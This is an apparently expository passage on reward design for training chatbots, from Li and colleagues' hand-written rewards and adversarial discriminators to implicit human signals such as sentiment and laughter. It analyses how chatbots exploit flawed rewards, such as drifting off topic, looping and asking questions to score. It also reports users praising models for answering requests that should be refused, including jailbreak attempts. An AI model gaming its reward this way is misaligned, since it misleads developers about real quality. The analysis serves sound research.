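| | "I'm 16." | "I'm 16, why are you asking?" |
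|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per word of a dull answer | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Ease of answering, $r_1$ | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cosine with the speaker's previous turn | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Information flow, $r_2$ | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Forward log-probability per word | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Backward log-probability per word | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Semantic coherence, $r_3$ | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Total reward | −0.40 | −0.25 |

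The longer reply is less probable per word, which lowers its reward by 0.15 after weighting. Its reward rises by 0.25 because a dull answer is less likely to follow it, and by another 0.05 because of the lower cosine. If its ease-of-answering score were below about 1.92, "I'm 16." would get the higher reward.

### Training in three stages

Li and colleagues started with the likelihood-trained model but did not put it straight into simulated conversations, because two chatbots that mostly say "I don't know" to each other produce little variety to learn from.

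The second stage therefore used mutual information as a reward to train the chatbot, instead of only to rank its finished replies. The policy sampled a list of candidate replies to a message, and the fixed forward and backward models scored each complete reply. REINFORCE used that score minus a baseline as the reward. Scores built from log-probabilities are negative, so without the baseline REINFORCE would make every sampled reply less probable.

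Li and colleagues switched gradually from likelihood to reward. For a reply of $T$ words, they used the likelihood loss on the first $L$ words and REINFORCE on the remaining $T - L$, then slowly reduced $L$ to zero. In a ten-word reply, only the last two words are learned by trial and error when $L = 8$, and all ten are when $L = 0$.

In the third stage, two copies of the chatbot talked to each other. One replied to an opening message, the other replied to that exchange, and they continued taking turns. Li and colleagues sampled 10 million subtitle messages and kept as openings the 0.8 million that were least likely to get the answer "I don't know what you are talking about". They wanted openings that were easy to respond to, and gave "why?" as an example of a bad one. Early practice conversations lasted two turns and later ones up to five. They stopped at five because the chatbot generated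 five candidate replies at each turn, which makes 3,125 possible five-turn conversations from one opening.

This stage trained the policy on the full three-term reward $R$, added up over the conversation:

$$\nabla J \approx \sum_{i} \nabla \log p(a_i \mid u_i, m_i) \sum_{j=1}^{T} R(a_j)$$

As printed, the formula credits each reply with the reward of the entire conversation, including earlier turns that the reply could not have influenced. The rewards from those turns add noise to the estimate but do not bias it. Every word in a reply also receives the same credit.

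### Results

Li and colleagues compared the finished chatbot with the model trained only on likelihood and with mutual information reranking. They measured the length of simulated conversations started from 1,000 test openings, the variety of the replies, and BLEU on 2,500 pairs.

| System | Average simulated turns | Different words / all words | Different word pairs / all words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
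| Likelihood | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
| Mutual information reranking | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

The trained chatbot had the longest conversations and the most varied output. Its BLEU score was lower than that of mutual information reranking, meaning its wording overlapped less with what people had said at the same point in the conversation. Li and colleagues expected this because they had not trained it to predict the human reply, and they did not use BLEU to judge success.

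Three crowdworkers judged each comparison between the trained chatbot and the mutual information system. They found the two about equally good on 500 single replies, where the chatbot won 40% of the comparisons, lost 36% and tied the rest. When they were asked which reply would be easier to respond to, the chatbot won 52% and lost 23%. On 200 simulated conversations of five turns, it won 72% and lost 12%.

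The improvement is larger the further the judges look beyond a single reply, as expected from a reward based on later turns. The judgments on ease of answering also support the first term, because people who had never seen the list of dull phrases agreed that the chatbot's replies had become easier to answer.

The source of the gain over reranking is less clear. Li and colleagues report no results for the chatbot after the second stage, when it had been trained on mutual information but not yet on simulated conversations. The gain could have come from that stage, from the simulated conversations, or from both. They also did not train the chatbot with any one of the three reward terms left out.

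### What the length measure can show

Li and colleagues ended a simulated conversation when a speaker gave a dull reply, or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. They detected dull replies by checking the text against a list of eight phrases. They also limited every conversation to fewer than eight turns.

The ease-of-answering term also uses eight dull phrases. Whether or not the two lists are identical, this term penalises replies that make the first stopping condition likely, and the information-flow term penalises the second. So the increase from 3.40 to 4.48 turns mostly shows that the chatbot learned to avoid what the reward penalised. Two programs reading out unrelated lines from film scripts would usually reach the cap, since they would seldom use a listed phrase or repeat themselves. A chatbot that replaced "I have no idea" with an unlisted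 equivalent would also have longer conversations.

The chatbot was also talking to a copy of itself, so the measure cannot detect replies that a copy can easily continue but a person might find strange. The judges are a better check, but they only read the simulated conversations, and nobody in the experiment talked to the chatbot.

The published samples suggest another reason for caution about the 72% figure. In one, the mutual information system is asked where it is going and mentions the restroom, and then both speakers say "See you later" until the sample ends. With the trained chatbot, the same opening leads to an exchange about a police station, until one speaker says "I don't know what you are talking about" at the seventh turn. Most readers would prefer the second conversation, but a simple rule forbidding speakers to repeat their last turn would also have removed the loop, without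 reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues did not compare their chatbot with such a rule.

Even so, other researchers adopted the test. *WeaSuL* (2021), which trains dialogue agents against a simulated user, stops its conversations in almost the same way, with nine dull phrases, the same 80% threshold for consecutive replies and a maximum of 20 turns. It applies these rules only once a conversation has passed the average number of turns in its data.

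### How the reward goes wrong

The information-flow term is the negative logarithm of a cosine, so it grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero. It is 0.69 at a cosine of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01. The logarithm of a negative cosine is undefined, so anyone who implements the formula has to put some kind of floor on the cosine.

Every halving of the cosine adds 0.25 × log 2, or about 0.17, to the weighted reward. The first halving, from 1 to 0.5, separates a speaker who repeats a sentence from one who says something related. A listener would not notice a halving from 0.02 to 0.01, but it raises the reward by the same amount. Because the coherence reward $r_3$ has a weight of 0.5, a gain of 0.17 can offset a fall of about 30% in the reply's average probability per word.

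Suppose a third answer to "How old are you?" is completely off topic. Its ease-of-answering score is 2.5, the same as the question in the table, but its coherence is −4.0. With a cosine of 0.5, its total would be −1.20, far below the other two. With a cosine of 0.01, its total would be 0.625 + 1.151 − 2.0 = −0.22, higher than both.

Li and colleagues do not report how small the cosines became in practice, so the paper doesn't show whether this happened. They report that the chatbot sometimes started a less relevant topic mid-conversation, which they attribute to the reward's trade-off between relevance and repetition. A term that keeps rewarding distance from the previous turn would encourage such shifts.

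The ease-of-answering reward has a similar shape. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities of dull phrases, so a chatbot gets the same reward for halving a dull phrase's per-word probability whether the phrase was common or already improbable.

A second fault was that the chatbot often ended its replies with a question, leaving the other speaker to continue the conversation. Asked for its full name, it answered "What's yours?" To "I don't want to go home tonight" it answered "Why?", which Li and colleagues had described as a poor way to open a conversation. Questions can be good conversation, and the judges found the replies easier to answer. But the reward has no term for whether the chatbot answered the question it was asked, beyond what the two probabilities in $r_3$ capture.

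The clearest failure is a loop. In one simulated conversation, the first speaker asks for a name, and the second answers "Daniel." The first asks "How old are you?" and the second replies "Twelve. What's your name?" The first speaker also answers Daniel and, when asked its age, twelve. From then on, the same three lines keep repeating.

The reward cannot detect this loop. Two speakers are cycling through three lines, so each says three different lines before repeating one. The information-flow term compares a turn only with the same speaker's previous one, and those always differ. The chatbot's state holds only the last two turns, so the chatbot has no record of having said a line before. In this conversation, neither speaker repeats one of its own lines in full until the eighth turn, but practice conversations stopped at five turns and test conversations stopped before the eighth. Li and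 colleagues blame the short history, but a longer one would not have been enough by itself, because the reward would still have compared only a speaker's consecutive turns.

Their own criticism of the approach is harsher than most of these. They write that its fundamental problem is that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that ideally the chatbot would receive rewards from real people.

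### Later tests with other data and with people

Xu, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, reimplemented the method as a baseline for their own. They completed a publicly available implementation, trained it on conversations from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum, and chose eight dull replies by their frequency in that data. Three native speakers rated replies to 1,000 test conversations as 0 (irrelevant, senseless or ungrammatical), 1 (usable but perhaps uninformative) or 2 (relevant, informative and interesting).

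| System | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder with attention | 47.8% | 47.8% | 4.4% |
| Hand-written rewards | 39.3% | 46.2% | 14.2% |
| Likelihood-trained model with a random code for each reply | 34.9% | 47.1% | 18.0% |

The hand-written rewards clearly improved on the plain model, including on single replies, where the original study had found almost no gain over the stronger mutual information baseline. They also tripled the share of distinct words, from 0.033 to 0.100. But the third system, which uses no reward, did better with the judges. It adds a randomly drawn vector that influences the whole reply, which produced more interesting replies than the reward did.

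Xu and colleagues also had five people hold 100 conversations each with the rebuilt chatbot. A conversation ended when the tester felt it could not go on or when the chatbot repeated itself. These conversations averaged 4.54 turns, against 4.36 when the chatbot talked to a copy of itself. One of the researchers' own chatbots, trained by likelihood to choose a type of reply before writing it, averaged 5.24 turns with people. The plain encoder-decoder was not part of this test, so the results do not show whether the hand-written reward made conversations with people longer. The result also depends on how closely the rebuilt chatbot matches the original.

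*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (Saleh, Jaques and colleagues, 2019) combined a broader set of five rewards, which also had problems with live users. Formulas counted questions and repeated words and measured similarity to the other speaker's message, while classifiers scored sentiment and toxicity. The repetition penalty covered words from all the chatbot's previous turns, except function words and question words, so it closed the gap that had allowed the Daniel loop.

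The developers started from a likelihood-trained model and applied REINFORCE word by word. Crowdworkers then chatted with both versions about anything they liked. The REINFORCE-trained chatbot was less toxic and more positive, but the sum of four ratings, each on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 14.27 to 13.84. The largest drop was in diversity, which fell from 4.43 to 3.67, while the rating for how well replies depended on what the person had typed rose from 2.47 to 2.80. The difference in the total is small, but it is still an awkward result for hand-written rewards, because the chatbot improved on what the developers had chosen to measure and people did not like it more overall.

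### A reward from a classifier

A program might learn from examples what makes a good conversation, if a formula cannot cover it. Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, gives a practical reason to try this. Rewards from people are costly and hard to collect at scale, and a trained classifier can replace the human judge.

*Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) trained a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell human replies from generated ones. Given the conversation so far and a reply, the discriminator outputs the probability that a person wrote the reply, and the chatbot receives that probability as its reward.

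In image generation, the discriminator's error can flow directly back into the generator. In text generation, picking separate words blocks that flow, so the chatbot has to learn by REINFORCE. Training alternated between the two networks, with five discriminator updates for each chatbot update.

This reward is learned because no one writes down what makes a reply human. The discriminator's parameters come from labelled examples and keep changing as the chatbot changes. If a chatbot trained on the 2016 formula stops using the eight listed phrases and starts overusing a ninth, the formula will never penalise the new phrase unless a developer adds it to the list. With a discriminator, the ninth phrase would soon appear much more often in the machine's training examples than in the human ones, and the discriminator would learn to score replies containing it lower. Developers still choose human-likeness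 as the goal. Li and colleagues also removed training examples with replies shorter than five words and gave less weight to replies made of common words, for both the adversarial chatbot and the plain one.

When a whole reply gets a single score, plain REINFORCE gives every word in it the same reward. If the message is "What's your name?" and the chatbot answers "I don't know", it discourages "I", "don't" and "know" equally, even though "I" could also begin a good answer such as "I am John". Li and colleagues therefore tried to give each word its own reward. For each partial reply, the chatbot samples five ways to complete the sentence, and the average discriminator score of the five completions becomes the reward. A 20-word reply therefore takes 100 sampled sentences. They also trained a discriminator to score partial replies directly, which was much faster but less accurate.

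With either kind of reward, training broke down after a few hours unless the adversarial updates alternated with ordinary likelihood training on human replies. If the chatbot happened to get worse, the discriminator recognised nearly all its replies as machine-written. The rewards were then all low and didn't show the chatbot how to improve, because a randomly sampled reply is almost never a good one. The method therefore needed the likelihood training to keep the chatbot close to normal language, much as the 2016 reward needed its coherence term.

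On 200 single replies, judges preferred the adversarial chatbot to mutual information reranking 62% of the time and preferred reranking 18% of the time. On simulated three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned reward is more general than the hand-written one, which had improved only whole conversations. The comparison is indirect because each study tested its own method against mutual information reranking, with conversations of different lengths. Still, the adversarial chatbot's 62% to 18% on single replies is a much larger margin than the 40% to 36% for the hand-written reward.

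Li and colleagues also trained a separate evaluator and measured how often it classified a machine's reply as human. A rate of 0.5 would mean it could not tell the two apart. The best adversarial chatbot reached 0.098, against 0.073 for mutual information reranking and 0.037 for beam search from the plain model. Sampling from the plain model reached 0.372, although many of those replies were incoherent. To detect incoherent replies, they also measured how accurately a classifier could tell each system's replies from random human lines. The accuracy was only 0.679 for sampling, compared with about 0.95 for the adversarial chatbot.

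The evaluator was not very reliable. On test cases where Li and colleagues knew the correct result in advance, such as human conversations labelled as both human and machine, its error rate was off by 0.193 on average. That is several times the gap between the adversarial chatbot and reranking, so the human judgments are better evidence.

Unlike the formula, the discriminator also doesn't account for how the conversation might continue. It scores one reply given the conversation so far, and Li and colleagues did not simulate what would follow. People often end conversations, change the subject or say that they don't know, so a chatbot that does the same in the right places can earn the full reward.

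## Signals in people's replies as rewards

Li and colleagues wanted chatbots to receive rewards from real people, but neither their formula nor their discriminator used people's responses to the chatbot. A person's next message often gives some evidence of what they thought of the last reply. They may laugh, say thank you, answer at length, or type "ok" and leave. An implicit signal is a cue like these that developers turn into a reward without asking the person for a rating. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as an upvote or a score.

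### Who has to act

Implicit signals differ from hand-designed rewards in that a chatbot cannot raise them without the person's response. Both can be computed with hand-written rules, such as counting the laughs in a person's message or checking for eight dull phrases. But a chatbot can raise its information-flow reward by changing its own words, whatever the other speaker does, while the count of laughs goes up only if the person laughs. An upvote also depends on the person, but the person means it as a judgment of the reply.

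In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) rewarded their chatbot for asking questions, because psychologists describe asking questions as part of active listening. A question invites a reply, but the chatbot earns this reward whether or not the person gives one. Jaques and colleagues call the reward "easily exploitable by the agent itself" and leave it out of the total that they call the implicit human reward.

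They did include a reward for similarity in meaning between the person's message and the chatbot's reply, and they grouped it with rewards that depend on a positive response from the person. But the person sends that message before the chatbot replies, so the chatbot can earn this reward alone too. It would get the highest possible score by sending the message straight back. If the formula compared the reply with the person's next message, the score would also depend on whether the person took up the chatbot's subject or wording. The follow-up study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), put similarity in a separate group of "interaction rewards".

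When a chatbot talks with a person, the conversation's length depends on both of them, because the person has to decide to continue. People may continue for reasons other than enjoyment. In the 2019 study, people could rate a chatbot only after at least three turns, so someone who wanted to submit a rating had to keep going even if they disliked the chatbot.

People also keep talking when they are arguing. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), one signal based on conversation length gave replies a 12-point lead over the baseline in annotators' overall judgements. But such signals also tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly replies, while signals that combined length with positive sentiment or joy tended to produce fewer.

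### Cobot

Developers used people's reactions as rewards well before neural chatbots. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people talk and type verbs to act toward one another. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two people to each other, comment on the mood of the room, start a round of a word game, or bring up a topic such as sports.

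Isbell and colleagues gave people two verbs, "reward" and "punish", for explicit feedback. They also counted verbs that people already used in LambdaMOO to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker implicit feedback. These verbs are borderline between explicit and implicit, because a person who hugs Cobot is expressing approval, perhaps as a joke, but may not be thinking about training it.

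Cobot took 63,123 actions in five months, and people gave feedback on 3,171 of them, or 5%. Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer, while one person gave it 594 times. Cobot learned to choose the word game 99% of the time for this person.

The average reward nevertheless fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people get bored with things they used to enjoy, and that satisfied people stop giving feedback. Two of Cobot's most active trainers gave less feedback as the experiment went on, although Cobot had learned what they liked. Explicit feedback is therefore scarce and can become scarcer as the program improves.

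### Two ways to do without the person

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Implicit Feedback for Open Domain Conversation Generation*, used the term "implicit feedback" for something else. They rewarded a chatbot for the stance and sentiment of its own candidate replies, and for avoiding replies likely to bring the conversation to a standstill. In training, it talked to another chatbot. By the criterion of who has to act, these are hand-designed rewards. With the notation of the 2016 formula, the sentiment reward is

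$$r(a) = f(a)\,\left[\log p(a \mid u, m) + \log p_{\text{back}}(m \mid a)\right]$$

where $f(a)$ is a score from −2 for a very negative reply to 2 for a very positive one. Both logarithms are negative. If they add up to −10, a very positive reply earns −20 and a very negative one earns +20, so the formula as printed rewards hostility. The published samples are affectionate ("Thank you love", "I like you too"), so the code probably used a different sign.

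Zhang and colleagues gave these rewards and the 2016 reward equal weight. Three judges then held 75 conversations with the resulting chatbot and 75 with one trained only on the 2016 reward. Conversations with the new chatbot averaged 11.5 turns and a satisfaction score of 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 8.8 turns and 1.97 for the other. The number of judges was small, and the comparison cannot show whether people's reactions are useful as a reward, because neither chatbot was trained on them.

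Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *HappyBot*, came closer by training a model to predict the person's reaction. They first fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify the sentiment of a text with about 91% accuracy. They used this classifier to label the messages in conversation data, then trained a second BERT model to predict the sentiment of the next message from the conversation up to and including the reply. The second model's accuracy was about 71%. They trained the chatbot with REINFORCE, using this prediction as the reward, and combined it with ordinary likelihood training to keep the replies readable.

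Shin and colleagues based the reward on the predicted sentiment of the user's next message. Much of that sentiment comes from the topic, since a person whose dog has just died will sound sad after almost any reply. They therefore also subtracted a baseline, which a small model computed from the decoder's state. Because that state depends on the conversation so far, subtracting the baseline can remove much of the topic's effect and leave the part of the reward that depends on the reply.

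They compared this chatbot with one rewarded for the sentiment of its own reply. Three crowdworkers rated each system's replies in 50 conversations on scales from 1 to 5.

| System | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 3.01 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| Reward for the reply's own sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| Reward for the predicted sentiment of the next message | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.33 |
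| Human reply | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

In one example, a person writes that they froze when it was their turn to get on a roller coaster. The chatbot rewarded for the sentiment of its own replies answers, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" The one rewarded for the person's predicted reaction answers, "Oh wow! I bet you were scared." The second reply is less cheerful but more likely to get a friendly response.

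Shin and colleagues tested single replies without having anyone talk with the chatbots. During training, the predictor also replaces the person, so the chatbot can raise its reward by finding replies that the predictor overrates. HappyBot falls between the two types of reward because its predictor learned from how conversations continued, but no one reacts to the replies that the chatbot tries out.

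### The chat site and its raters

Jaques and colleagues used people's reactions directly as rewards. They trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations, then put them on a website where people could chat with them. Most of the chatbots were hierarchical versions of the encoder-decoder model, in which one recurrent network reads each message, a second updates a summary of the conversation after every message, and a third writes the reply. People could vote each reply up or down using arrows beside it.

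The site recorded the conversations. The researchers used offline reinforcement learning to train new chatbots on this fixed record, so the chatbots could not try new replies during training. The researchers then put these chatbots on the site and recruited crowdworkers to talk with and rate them.

| | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of message and reply for training | 14,232 | 45,179 |
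| Crowdworkers | 90 | 80 |
| Ratings in total | 718 | 600 |
| Minimum length before rating | 3 turns | 6 turns |
| Ratings per chatbot when comparing rewards | 45 | 40 |

The 2020 record had 46,061 pairs. Jaques and colleagues removed 882 that contained one-character responses, profanity or invalid input, so that the chatbots would not learn from people's bad behaviour. Each rating consisted of five scores from 1 to 7, for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness to what the person had typed, and empathy, giving a total between 5 and 35.

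The raters could type whatever they liked, so the chatbots faced messages that were not in the training record.

### The formulas

For sentiment, Jaques and colleagues used DeepMoji, a model trained on a very large number of tweets to predict which emojis they contain. For any message, it gives a probability $p_k$ to each of 64 common emojis. The researchers gave each emoji a weight $w_k$, higher for happier ones, and computed

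$$r_{\text{sentiment}} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k\, p_k$$

Suppose DeepMoji puts 0.7 of the probability on emojis with a weight of 1, 0.2 on emojis with a weight of 0, and 0.1 on emojis with a weight of −0.5. The reward is then 0.65. The researchers chose the weights after watching how well the model detected emotions in their chats, so the reward depends partly on their judgement.

A second sentiment reward depends on whether the most positive moment of a conversation comes after the most negative one. A conversation that goes from very negative to slightly less negative meets this condition, but one with sentiments of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 does not, although the person was happy throughout.

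The laughter reward is the number of times "ha" occurs in the person's response, so "haha" counts twice. A literal search would also find "ha" in "what", "that" and "have". The researchers report that laughter was extremely rare, so the code probably did not count these words. In 2020 they added other strings, such as "lol".

The words-elicited reward is the number of words in the person's response. For the question reward, the chatbot gets 0.5 if its reply contains a question word (how, what, where, why, when or who) and another 0.5 if it contains a question mark. "What?" therefore gets 1, and "I know what you mean" gets 0.5 even though it isn't a question. The similarity reward depends on how close the person's message and the chatbot's reply are, measured between the vectors a model produces for them.

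Conversation length is one number for a whole conversation, so the researchers had to divide it among the replies. In a conversation of $N$ utterances, utterance $n$ gets

$$r_{\text{length}}(n) = \gamma^{N-n} N$$

Longer conversations get more total reward, but most of it goes to the utterances near the end. The researchers trained with a discount of $\gamma = 0.5$. If they used the same value for this reward, the ninth utterance in a conversation of ten gets 5 and the first gets about 0.02. The first utterance in a conversation of four gets 0.5, so an opening gets more reward when the conversation ends sooner. Reinforcement learning would ordinarily correct this by also crediting the opening with later rewards. But each word is an action in these studies, and a discount of 0.5 per word reduces a reward ten words later to about a thousandth of its value.

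### How the rewards add up

The total reward in 2019 was a weighted sum, with each weight close to one seventh: questions 0.157, laughter 0.153, words elicited 0.148, sentiment 0.142, sentiment transition 0.142, similarity 0.138 and conversation length 0.120. The largest weight was on questions, a reward the chatbot can earn regardless of the user's reply.

Although the weights are nearly equal, the terms can contribute very different amounts to the reward. Suppose a person writes that their exams are over, the chatbot answers "That's great! What will you do now?" and the person types "haha sleep for a week". The reply's five words add 5 × 0.148 = 0.74 to the reward, the two laughs in "haha" add 0.31, and the chatbot's question adds 0.16. If the sentiment score is 0.65, it adds only 0.09. With raw values, the length of the person's reply would dominate the reward. The printed formula includes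 no rescaling, though the researchers may have rescaled the terms before adding them.

For the 2020 study, Jaques and colleagues computed 30 candidate rewards and compared their average values for replies that people had voted up, voted down or not voted on. They kept those that matched the votes. Conversation length was not higher for upvoted replies, so they dropped it. The final reward had eight terms:

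| Term | Weight | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the person's response | 0.10 | Person |
| Laughter in the person's response | 0.10 | Person |
| Similarity in meaning to the person's message | 0.15 | Chatbot |
| Words shared with the person's message | 0.15 | Chatbot |
| Asking questions | 0.10 | Chatbot |
| Sentiment of the chatbot's own reply | 0.10 | Chatbot |
| Little repetition within a reply | 0.15 | Chatbot |
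| Little repetition within the conversation | 0.15 | Chatbot |

The repetition rewards are the negative count of repeated words, excluding very common ones. The researchers used votes, a form of explicit feedback, to decide which candidate rewards to keep. They set the weights by hand after trying three sets and chatting with the resulting models. Only 0.20 of the total weight is on signals that need a reaction from the person.

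### The argument from sparsity

Jaques and colleagues prefer implicit signals to votes mainly because people seldom voted, even though the site encouraged them to. A reply without a vote doesn't show whether the person liked it, but the person's next message can always be scored for sentiment. If people voted on 5% of replies, as often as Cobot's users gave feedback, the 14,232 pairs from 2019 would contain about 700 votes, but they would provide a sentiment score for almost every reply.

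Another advantage of implicit rewards is that developers can compute new ones from old conversations. If they decide that laughter matters, they can count it in the existing record, but they cannot go back and ask the original participants for a new type of rating.

The argument for using the sentiment of people's replies as a reward, instead of their votes, assumes that sentiment is accurate enough to make up for being less direct. Suppose people vote on one chatbot reply in twenty, while every reply gets a sentiment score, and a vote identifies the better of two kinds of reply 90% of the time. If each score is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of twenty scores is right about 81% of the time, which is worse than the single vote. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The scores would also have to err in different directions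 for their errors to cancel out. If people are polite to every chatbot that flatters them, more data will not remove that error.

Implicit signals can be sparse too. Laughter needs no button, but it hardly ever occurred in the recorded conversations.

### One reward at a time

Jaques and colleagues compared the rewards by training a separate chatbot on each one. All the chatbots used the same learning algorithm, including a penalty for departing from the pretrained model, so only the reward differed within each study. The table gives the sum of the five ratings with 95% confidence intervals.

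| Reward | Who has to act | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the person's response | Person | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Words in the person's response | Person | 13.70 ± 1.44 | – |
| Sentiment transition | Person | 13.60 ± 1.63 | – |
| Laughter | Person | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Conversation length | Both | 13.57 ± 1.84 | – |
| Manual votes | Person, as a rating | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
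| Asking questions | Chatbot | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| Similarity in meaning | Chatbot | 12.43 ± 1.75 | 12.85 ± 1.77 |
| Shared words | Chatbot | – | 14.60 ± 2.00 |
| Sentiment of the chatbot's reply | Chatbot | – | 12.05 ± 1.91 |
| Little repetition | Chatbot | – | 15.48 ± 1.97 |

In 2019, the chatbot trained on people's sentiment scored 2.4 points higher than the one trained on votes. If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, the interval for this difference is about 0.2 to 4.6, which barely excludes zero. The gap would probably be smaller in a new test, because sentiment was picked as the best of several implicit signals after the results were known. The chatbots trained on words elicited, sentiment transition and conversation length scored about 0.6 points above the one trained on votes, and the one trained on laughter scored the same as votes. The second-best chatbot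 was trained to ask questions, without any signal from people.

The 2020 results do not support the claim that implicit signals beat explicit ones. The two signals that need a reaction from the person, sentiment and laughter, both scored slightly below votes. The best chatbot was trained with a hand-designed reward for avoiding repetition, and its lead of about one point over votes is well within the uncertainty. The caption of the 2020 comparison still reads, "Manual votes are outperformed by implicit signals." Jaques and colleagues also write that people's sentiment produced the highest-quality chatbot. It did score highest on the single rating for quality, at 2.60 against 2.53 for votes, but with intervals of about 0.5, that difference is no evidence of a real advantage.

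An appendix to the 2020 paper repeats the 2019 ratings as results for a different starting model, which had extra training to follow the sentiment and meaning of a conversation. Jaques and colleagues describe these ratings as consistent with their new ones, but the repeated ratings add no further evidence. In both studies, the pretrained model, without any of these rewards, scored higher than every chatbot in the table.

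The results partly support the argument from sparsity. In 2019, laughter, which was rare, did about as badly as votes, which is consistent with the argument. But some signals available for every reply were also poor guides to what people like. Similarity in meaning came last in 2019 and second to last in 2020, when the chatbot's own sentiment came last.

Another way to test a reward is to check whether the chatbot gets more of it from new people. The 2019 chatbot trained on sentiment got more positive responses, but the one trained to elicit words was not the best at getting long responses. The researchers suspect that 14,000 replies were too few for it to learn to elicit long ones. In both studies, the chatbot trained on votes received slightly fewer net upvotes than average.

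Votes may have done badly in 2019 because there were too few of them. In 2020, with about three times as much data, the score for votes rose from 13.00 to 14.53, while the score for sentiment fell from 15.40 to 14.40. But the starting model and the raters had also changed, and the score for laughter rose by almost as much as the score for votes, so the extra data may not explain the improvement.

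## Whether these signals measure good conversation

Using people's reactions as a reward makes sense only under three conditions. People's reactions to a chatbot must reflect what they value in a conversation. The number a program computes from those reactions, such as a sentiment score, must be higher for conversations people value more. And when training raises that number, the conversations must also get better by people's standards. A signal can work well on ordinary conversations and still fail as a training target, because a trained chatbot starts to produce replies that were rare in those conversations.

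### What people value and how they react

Participants in *What Makes a Good Conversation? Challenges in Designing Truly Conversational Agents* (2019) said good conversations involve common ground, trust, active listening and humour. How much each one mattered depended on the purpose of the conversation and on the partner. Some of these correspond to implicit signals. Humour leads to laughter, and a long conversation is some evidence of trust, since one participant would not bother having one with someone untrustworthy. But trust builds up over many exchanges, so the sentiment of a single message is little evidence of it. Fixed weights on the signals will also be wrong for some conversations, since laughter is a poor measure of how well a chatbot talks to someone who has just lost a parent.

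People also react for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reply. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of conversations with language models, LMSYS, from a site where people compare models, and WildChat, from a service that gave free access to GPT models in return for chat logs. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than messages picked at random. When the researchers read them, they found that people tended to praise a model for answering a request it should have refused. In LMSYS, many were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it past its safety rules, and praised it to encourage it to go further. A sentiment classifier would correctly score that praise as positive, and a developer who used the score as a reward would train the chatbot to answer such requests.

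### Checking the signals against votes

In 2020, Jaques and colleagues checked their candidate rewards against people's votes and found that neither specificity nor conversation length was higher in upvoted replies.

It is not surprising that conversation length failed this check, because people voted on single replies, and every reply in a conversation, good or bad, has the same value for conversation length. Length could still separate good chatbots from bad ones. It is more surprising that specificity failed, because it is scored for each reply. Either people did not vote for specific replies, or the score measured specificity poorly.

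Passing the check is not strong evidence either. People voted rarely, so the replies with votes may not be typical, and with 30 candidates a few could match the votes by luck. A real difference in averages can also be too small to show which of two replies is better. The rewards were also not chosen by votes alone. The appendix lists laughter in the chatbot's own replies among the rewards that matched the votes, but the final formula has a reward for asking questions instead.

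The same study allows a more direct test. It reports average scores for six chatbots, which were the pretrained model and five versions trained further with different algorithms. The scores include the total of the five ratings, the votes, and human reward, which covers the sentiment and laughter in people's messages. Calculated from these averages, ratings have a correlation of 0.96 with votes and 0.16 with human reward. For a second set of six chatbots, built from another starting model, the correlations are 0.91 and −0.50.

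Six chatbots is a small sample, and votes and ratings should agree because both are deliberate judgements by the same people. But those people's reactions in the same conversations were almost unrelated to their judgements. The pretrained model had the best rating of the first six (16.03) but a slightly below-average human reward (−0.04), while the worst-rated chatbot (8.70) had a slightly higher human reward (0.01).

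This weakens the argument that implicit signals make up for their imprecision by being available for every reply.

### Rating a reply and rating a conversation

How well ratings measure the quality of a conversation depends on the situation in which people give them. In a static evaluation, annotators read a few lines of conversation, often from the chatbot's training data, and judge one reply. In an interactive evaluation, they talk with the chatbot and judge it afterwards.

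*Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference between judging a single reply and judging a whole conversation, using a chatbot trained on film dialogue. In a live chat, a person says they feel sad and the chatbot answers "no". When the person insists, it apologises twice and adds that it doesn't want to know. The person then says "you're weird", and it answers "i'm sorry" again. That answer is reasonable by itself, and an annotator who sees only the last exchange can't know that the chatbot keeps using the same phrase.

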